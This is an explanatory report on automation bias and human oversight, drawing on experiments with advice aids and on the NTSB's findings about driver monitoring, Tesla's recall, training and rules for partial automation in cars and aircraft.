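*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured separately how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, considering travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

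Students saw how much weight the aid gave to each factor on every mission. On half of the missions, they also saw how it had calculated each vehicle's scores. If the aid had overlooked rain on the route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its calculation, and a student could spot the error by comparing the calculation with the map.

| Measure | Weights only | Weights and calculations |
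|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, as rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

By these figures, the share of right choices rose from about 82.5 to 86.5 per cent, almost entirely because students accepted good advice more often. They caught hardly any more of the aid's errors, although the evidence was on the screen. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found the same pattern in a similar task. More information made decisions faster and reduced workload, but people did not reject wrong advice more often. The paper attributes the faster decisions to its icons and graphs, where other studies had mostly used text.

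Reviews disagree about the average effect of automation transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several reviews that link transparency with better use of automation. But Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The term "transparency" covers such different displays that an average may be a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

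Some of the most promising results come from a display that shows the situation rather than the machine's reasoning. In the air traffic control experiment that Wickens describes, an aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, and its first wrong recommendation sent one aircraft towards another. Ordinary radar screens show traffic from above, which makes it hard to see where a climb will lead. Half of the 48 participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights. The side view greatly reduced the harm from the aid's first failure and slightly improved routine performance.

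The side view let controllers check the advice against the traffic, including aircraft that the aid had missed. The signallers on the Cambrian line had no such independent check.

Extra panels may also take attention away from other work. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once. Software could take over some tasks when it estimated that the pilot was overloaded. In half the sessions, a panel showed this estimate and the thresholds the software used.

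Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend showing such information only on demand, but their data give limited support for this. Pilots rated their workload at 61.0 out of 100 with the panel and 61.4 without it. They also appear to have scored better on multitasking and anticipating events with the panel, although they understood the current situation less well.

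The experiment also compared software that took over tasks by itself with software that suggested a change and left the pilot to make it. Pilots who made the change themselves averaged about 0.84 out of 1 on questions testing their understanding of the situation, compared with 0.64 for pilots whose software took over by itself. This is a stronger result, but one of the questions was which tasks had been automated, and a pilot who had pressed the switch would be more likely to remember that.

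Another option is to give people information without advice, so that they have to reach their own conclusion. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students, who made a similar choice between uncrewed vehicles. The system recommended a vehicle on half of the missions and was right 82.5 per cent of the time. Two thirds of the students also saw its calculations and had to judge their accuracy after each mission.

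Recommendations made the students only slightly less careful. They judged the calculations correctly 93 per cent of the time with a recommendation and 94 per cent without one. They chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with recommendations and 85 per cent without. Withholding recommendations is therefore hard to justify, because it led to about four fewer right choices in every 100 missions and only one more correct judgement in every 100 calculations.

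Correct decisions also took longer when students could see the calculations, averaging 17.8 seconds compared with 14.2 without them. Students with the most detailed graphs were faster (15.7 seconds) than those with simpler ones (19.9 seconds), so the delay depended on the design as well as the amount of information.

### Showing how sure the machine is

Showing drivers the model's confidence could help them decide which readings to check, such as the 80 in the invented case, and so prevent some commission errors.

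Tatasciore and colleagues tested this too. For about half of their students, each recommendation was labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". They taught these students that the aid was right 60 per cent of the time with the first label and 90 per cent with the second, which was true in the experiment. Students rejected 74 per cent of wrong recommendations with the lower label, but only 64 per cent with the higher one. They accepted 87 per cent of right recommendations with the lower label and 91 per cent with the higher one.

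The students clearly used the labels, but did no better overall than students without them. Each group followed about seven wrong recommendations per 100 missions. The labels made people more careful with some advice and less careful with the rest, and the effects cancelled out. When the aid was highly confident, students made the right choice about 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always followed its advice.

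In an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, pilots used an aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of the pilots who saw the confidence level rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

A graded alarm shows uncertainty in a simpler form, with a caution for a possible danger and a warning for a probable one. Suppose that a car gives every situation a danger score, as in the earlier example, with scores centred on 0 in safe cases and 3 in dangerous ones. If one case in 100 is dangerous, a single alarm that sounds above a score of 2 will be right 27 per cent of the time. The designer could split it into a caution for scores from 2 to 3 and a warning for scores above 3:

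| Signal | Real dangers in 10,000 cases | False alarms in 10,000 cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 84 | 225 | 27% |
| Caution | 34 | 212 | 14% |
| Warning | 50 | 13 | 79% |

The graded system catches the same dangers and gives the same number of false alarms as an ungraded one, but drivers have good reason to act at once on a warning. However, they may learn to ignore cautions, which account for 34 of the 84 dangers detected. Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether such grading helps people. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which graded alarms produced better results than simple ones, but also work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people did no better when an aid showed its certainty as a rating, a ratio or a percentage.

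Confidence displays also depend on the machine detecting something. The Ford in Philadelphia first detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before hitting it, so a display of its confidence in that detection would have come too late. A permanent notice that, above 65 mph, the car does not normally slow for stationary vehicles would not have depended on detection.

### Explanations that make checking easier

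Explanations meant to help people spot faulty reasoning can make a recommendation more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. Tatasciore and colleagues found that students who saw an automated aid's calculations were more inclined to agree with it. They also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more information about an aid's reasoning rejected less of its wrong advice.

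Results from data analysis conflict as well. Ziadeh and Knoche found studies in which people considered a recommendation for longer after seeing evidence against it, and others in which such evidence only added mental work. Notes on a model's training and known biases reduced automation bias in one study but had no effect in others. Subject experts relied less on explanations of single recommendations because they could judge the data themselves, and they were more interested in how the model worked overall.

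Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for such differences. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out themselves and the benefit of being right, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough. They tested this in five experiments, in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when given explanations if the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check.

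This fits the earlier calculation, in which checking a sign reader was worthwhile only when an error would do more than 10,000 units of harm. An explanation that cut the effort of a check from 1 unit to 0.2 would lower that threshold to 2,000. For example, the dashboard could show the camera's picture of the sign next to the number 80. Seeing the mud at a glance would be much easier for a driver than reading an account of how the model classified the sign. The picture would not help if the camera had photographed the wrong sign or missed it.

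### Deciding before seeing the advice

People rely more on a machine's advice if they see it before they give their own answer, so one remedy is to ask for their answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people stop and think: delaying the advice, and making people press a button to see it. These designs, taken together, made people accept wrong advice less often than when they were simply given the advice and an explanation. But users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

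People may avoid a tool they dislike, or type in any answer to get to the advice. In the 2026 experiment, the West Point cadets and members of the public answered before seeing any advice, yet some still switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how many errors answering first prevented.

Pilots can do something similar by working out what a display should show before they look at it. If the captain at Strasbourg had noted that his planned angle meant a descent of roughly 1,000 feet a minute, the crew would have had a figure to compare with the 3,300 on the display. The calculation takes a little time before the approach and does not slow the crew down during it.

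### Call-outs and cross-checks

Airlines used procedures that make people check machines long before anyone tested such procedures with AI. In a call-out, a pilot says a reading or mode change aloud, often at a set height, and in a cross-check, the other pilot confirms it from the instruments. Both are meant to catch mode errors, wrong entries and gradual changes that neither pilot has noticed.

Pairs of students in Skitka's experiment made about as many errors as individuals, so having two people is not enough. A call-out gives the second person something specific to check at a set moment, and it works better if the pilots check against different sources. If both read the number that one of them has just entered, they may confirm that it is on the display without asking whether it makes sense.

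It also matters which readings a check covers. At 500 feet, Asiana 214's airspeed was correct for landing, so a check of speed alone would have found nothing wrong. A check that also covered engine power and rate of descent would have revealed the problem.

Crews can also leave out a check when they are busy. The pilots at Strasbourg missed a required height check while concentrating on lining up with the approach path. A response that is repeated often can also become a habit. Many British train drivers said they had cancelled a warning automatically, and a pilot can repeat a familiar phrase in the same way. Accident reports are poor evidence of how often call-outs work, because a crew that catches an error seldom has an accident.

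### What can help when seconds count

Most experiments on advice give people more time than a driver has. The students choosing uncrewed vehicles typically took more than ten seconds to make a decision. Wang's drivers could see each hazard, or a clue to it, at least eight seconds ahead, yet on average they took control only about one second before the collision would have happened.

People can also get back to the controls much faster than they recover from a distraction. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over a vehicle. A driver typically has three or four seconds to take over, which is too little time to read an explanation, compare percentages or give an answer before seeing the machine's.

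Remedies that take time are more useful before an emergency. A driver can learn a system's limits before using it, and a crew can agree on the expected rate of descent before starting the approach. A remote agent whose car has already stopped may have time to record their own answer before seeing the software's. When only seconds remain, a clear warning that calls for one practised action is more likely to help. Pilots, for example, should not stop to cross-check a TCAS collision advisory.

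People also need to be able to act on what they learn. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 12 papers on human oversight and concluded that transparency is not enough if the operator cannot intervene. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302, for example, knew what to switch off but could not then move the stabiliser by hand.

Some machines work too fast for people to catch their errors one at a time. For these, the National Academies describe an arrangement in which a person isn't expected to intervene before an error occurs but may be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves. Waymo's new way of signaling to its cars that a whole area has lost power is a control of this kind.

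## Driver monitoring, training and rules

Displays and checklists only help operators who look at them. Other remedies monitor or train operators to keep them attentive, or restrict where and how fast a system can run.

### How a driver monitoring system works

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is paying attention to the road. Simpler systems only detect whether the driver's hands are turning the steering wheel slightly, while others use a camera. The Ford Mach-E has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes and head. Its software works out which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instruments, a side window or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when that zone is the windscreen.

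The NTSB describes what happens when the driver looks elsewhere:

1. A timer starts.
2. After five seconds, a warning appears among the instruments and a chime sounds. If the driver is already looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
4. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

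The timer returns to zero as soon as the camera detects a gaze at the windscreen, even one lasting only 0.2 seconds.

A camera can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. Ford designed this system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from uneven steering, so it works only while the driver is steering. Neither was designed to detect a drunk driver in hands-free mode, such as the one in Philadelphia. The NTSB repeated its recommendation that NHTSA require all new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. A US law had already set a deadline for NHTSA to issue a rule on such technology, but the agency missed it.

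### Glances and phones that counted as attention

In San Antonio, the driver received alerts for two long looks away from the road, but none for the shorter looks in the last five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This slightly overstates the proportion, because the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, and the look that triggered it must have begun at least five seconds earlier. Over 35 seconds, the proportion is still at least 40 per cent.

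In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as watching the road while she was probably looking at a phone. In November 2024, investigators tried to reproduce this in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford site. They seated a man in the position shown in the photograph from the crash and asked him to look at a series of points, with and without a phone in his hands.

When he looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel, the software classified him as looking at the instruments, which would have started the timer. When he looked at a phone held in the same place, upright or sideways, the software classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from below, so it could not detect that the phone was blocking his view. The phone also stood higher than the marker, so his eyes were probably at nearly the same angle as when looking at the road.

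The test shows that drivers can escape detection in this way, but with only one man in a parked car, it cannot show how often they do. According to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, a Ford spokesperson pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns how Ford designed the system, because the timer reset when Ford intended it to.

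### Adding up the glances

Suppose that a driver on a motorway looks at a phone for 4 seconds, looks up for 0.3 seconds, and keeps repeating this. The share of time spent looking away is

4 / (4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.93

or 93 per cent. A five-second timer that resets after 0.2 seconds never triggers an alert. At 70 mph, the car travels about 125 metres during each look at the phone.

Software would catch this driver if it added up the time spent looking away during the last 30 seconds and triggered an alert when the total reached 10 seconds. The total would be 4 seconds after the first look at the phone and 8 after the second. It would reach 10 during the third, 10.6 seconds after the driver first looked down.

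To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for more than 3 seconds at a stretch or for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The driver has to look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the timer.

The reset rule still affects how much of the time a driver can look away. If two seconds of looking at the road cleared the whole total, a driver could look away three times for 2.9 seconds and once for 1.2, glancing at the road for 0.3 seconds in between, then watch the road for two seconds and start again. The driver would be looking away for 9.9 of every 12.8 seconds, or 77 per cent of the time. If nothing cleared the total early, the driver could look away for at most a third of the time.

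Stricter limits also produce more unnecessary alerts. Ford's software counts a look through a side window as looking away, although a driver needs to look there before changing lanes.

### Whether reminders and lockouts change drivers' habits

The best detailed evidence comes from the study Homendy mentioned, in which drivers learned to use the gaps between warnings. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for four weeks. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

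The cars monitored drivers through the steering wheel, not the cabin camera. If the car detected no turning force, it first displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, it added beeps. As a last resort, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
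|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers triggered 26 per cent more first-stage alerts per mile but 64 per cent fewer escalated ones. They had learned to respond before the warnings became annoying, but they had not become more attentive, at least around the time of an alert. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time around first-stage alerts that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended than in the first week.

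Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out deter serious misuse, but the fall from nine lockouts to one is weak evidence for this. Only four drivers had any lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16. The study had no comparison group driving cars without a lockout, so the drivers may just have been getting used to the car. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, twice within two seconds, which suggests they had either not read the message or not understood it.

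The steering-wheel sensor was also a poor measure of attention. In 52 per cent of the first-stage alerts where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers also silenced alerts 126 times by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. A camera avoids some of these problems, but nothing in the results suggests that drivers would be slower to learn the timing of its alerts.

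A companion study recorded three groups of drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist. Reagan, one of the researchers, says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three groups, but that the team could not be sure whether software changes explained the differences between the groups. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about the NTSB's view that later versions of a system make drivers less attentive.

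### Tesla's 2023 recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, all those in the United States with Autopilot, because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part.

Tesla's remedy was a software update. It enlarged the attention warnings and, in two models, moved them higher on the screen. It made the attention checks stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. The update also added an optional setting to reduce mode confusion. In the usual setting, a driver who accidentally turned the wheel could switch off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. With the new option, both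 would switch off and the car would slow noticeably.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost its grip on the road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. The fifth part of the remedy was meant to address this problem, but owners of recalled cars had to find the option in a menu and switch it on.

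NHTSA cannot tell from the twenty crashes alone whether the update failed, because the update might have prevented many others. It would need crash rates per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, and it asked Tesla for the mileage. Its own tests provide more direct evidence about one part of the remedy. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update.

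NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, as having the software. This shows how quickly a manufacturer can change cars already on the road, but not whether drivers behave differently in them. The query also excludes Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA is investigating separately.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Unlike reminders, which people get while using a system, training is meant to change their behavior in advance. One approach is to let them experience the machine's failures safely.

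In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers told everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only half of the participants saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The team recorded how much of the relevant plant data each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis, which measured checking directly, unlike the 1993 experiments on complacency.

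People who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked more than those who had only heard about them, but they still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked least. The experiment had 24 participants, and it is better evidence that such training increases checking than that it prevents errors. It also cannot show how long the benefit lasts. If people gradually check less when nothing goes wrong, they would probably need to repeat the training from time to time.

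The result may help explain why telling Skitka's students to check their aid had little effect. Experiencing failures may persuade people more than instructions do, but practice with wrong advice may not prepare them for a machine that gives no warning.

Aviation regulators have concentrated on the skills pilots need after automation fails. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly manually at low speed or without reliable airspeed readings, and to recover from a full stall. Air France 447's copilots faced both unreliable airspeed readings and a full stall. European rules that took effect in December 2019 require trainee airline pilots to practise recovering from unusual attitudes in a real aeroplane. The FAA also published non-binding guidance in 2022 that encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

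Practicing emergencies that pilots expect may prepare them poorly for unexpected ones. Casner, Geven and Williams reported in 2013 that airline pilots handled emergencies such as stalls less well when the events were unexpected than when they followed the familiar pattern of a training session. Airlines can vary the exercises, but pilots in a simulator always know that something is likely to go wrong.

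Most drivers receive no comparable training, and it is doubtful how much it would help. The 14 people in the Tesla study had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, yet four of them ignored warnings until the car locked them out of the automation. The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the partial-automation crashes it has investigated, although it knew little about the Philadelphia driver's experience. Training can correct false beliefs about what a car will do, but it is less likely to stop someone who knows the rules from picking up a phone.

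### Limits on where and how fast a system runs

A manufacturer can also stop people from using a system in places where it works badly. The NTSB praises Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways, because the restriction does not depend on drivers obeying the manual.

The limits were looser in other respects. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. A car needs more than three times as far to stop from 113 mph as from 62, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. A lower speed limit at road works did not by itself end hands-free driving, although closed or narrowed lanes usually did.

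The NTSB wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to make the car hold a more suitable speed. For example, the software could allow less speeding in road works, where the driver has more to watch. Neither change would require the driver to know the sensors' limits.

Designers can also give drivers more to do by letting them share the steering. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on such systems. The car holds its lane less precisely, and the driver can feel this and stays more involved. This only works when drivers keep their hands on the wheel. BlueCruise did allow small steering adjustments in its hands-free mode, but neither driver was making any just before the crashes.

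### What the NTSB recommended and what is in force

The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot make rules. In March 2026, it made six new recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the US Department of Transportation. The table compares the recommendations' main points with existing requirements and tests.

| Subject | NTSB recommendation | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
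| Driver monitoring | Detect repeated short glances, and distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it | No requirement | The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP tests for repeated glances and phone use. |
| Speed | Set maximum speeds according to what the whole system can handle | No federal limit for partial automation | Euro NCAP tests cruise control against a stationary car at up to 81 mph. |
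| Emergency braking | Keep it on during partial automation | A stricter standard, FMVSS 127, applies from September 2031 | The EU requires emergency braking in new cars. |
| Crash data | Record the state of the automation, and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes | No requirement to record partial automation | The EU requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems. |

The recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles. More than two million Fords had BlueCruise or some of its elements in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, so changing only new vehicles would leave many existing ones as they are. Ford told CNN that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

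NHTSA has been slow to set a standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked it to develop one with SAE International. NHTSA later reported that SAE had shown little interest. The agency has continued its own research and says it has the expertise to write a standard alone.

Safety ratings fill part of the gap, but manufacturers can still sell cars that do badly in them. IIHS began rating partial automation in 2024 and gave 11 of the first 14 systems its lowest grade. Among other things, it tests whether a system notices a driver holding a phone-like object and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. The NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports disagreed about some cars but both rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals. Because most of the systems IIHS rated got its lowest grade, this was weak evidence that Ford's monitoring was good enough.

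UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, comes closest to a binding standard for partial automation as a whole. It applies in the European Union and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards. The regulation requires systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate warnings if not. Systems must also be able to prevent a driver who has been inattentive for too long from switching them on again during the same trip.

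FMVSS 127 sets requirements for cars' automatic braking. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and to brake automatically at speeds up to about 90 mph, both well below BlueCruise's limit of 113 mph. The NTSB considers that the standard covers crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but buyers cannot count on this protection until late 2031.

### Whether people can do the job that rules give them

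The EU's AI Act also sets general requirements for human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, overseers need to know what the system can and cannot do, detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and be able to stop it or change what it does.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI in most cars, trains and aircraft, because the Act leaves these to existing transport safety laws. EU regulators must take Article 14 into account when they write new rules under those laws. Many of the Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025.

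The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and AI that acts largely by itself. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two kinds. EASA expects developers of these systems to give users explanations that suit the task and the time available. It proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

All these rules rely on people to supervise machines, and the NTSB itself considers people poorly suited to that task. Saghafian and colleagues warn that operators remain responsible for the consequences while understanding and controlling less of what happens. Requiring them to supervise could therefore do more to determine who is blamed for an accident than to prevent it.

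They answer that oversight requires more than watching. The person needs enough knowledge to recognise a problem, and the authority and practical ability to correct it. On this view, putting someone in front of a screen is not oversight if that person cannot realistically catch the failure in time. This is a good answer for jobs such as air traffic control, where a controller may have minutes to compare advice with the traffic. It is less convincing for drivers, who have full authority over the car but may have only seconds to use it.

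In the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, the stopped Honda was in view long enough that a system that kept the driver's eyes on the road might have prevented the collision. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the driver was drunk and had a much shorter view, so an alert about her phone might not have been enough. A limit on the car's speed would have given her and the automation more time and made any collision less severe, even if she had never looked up.
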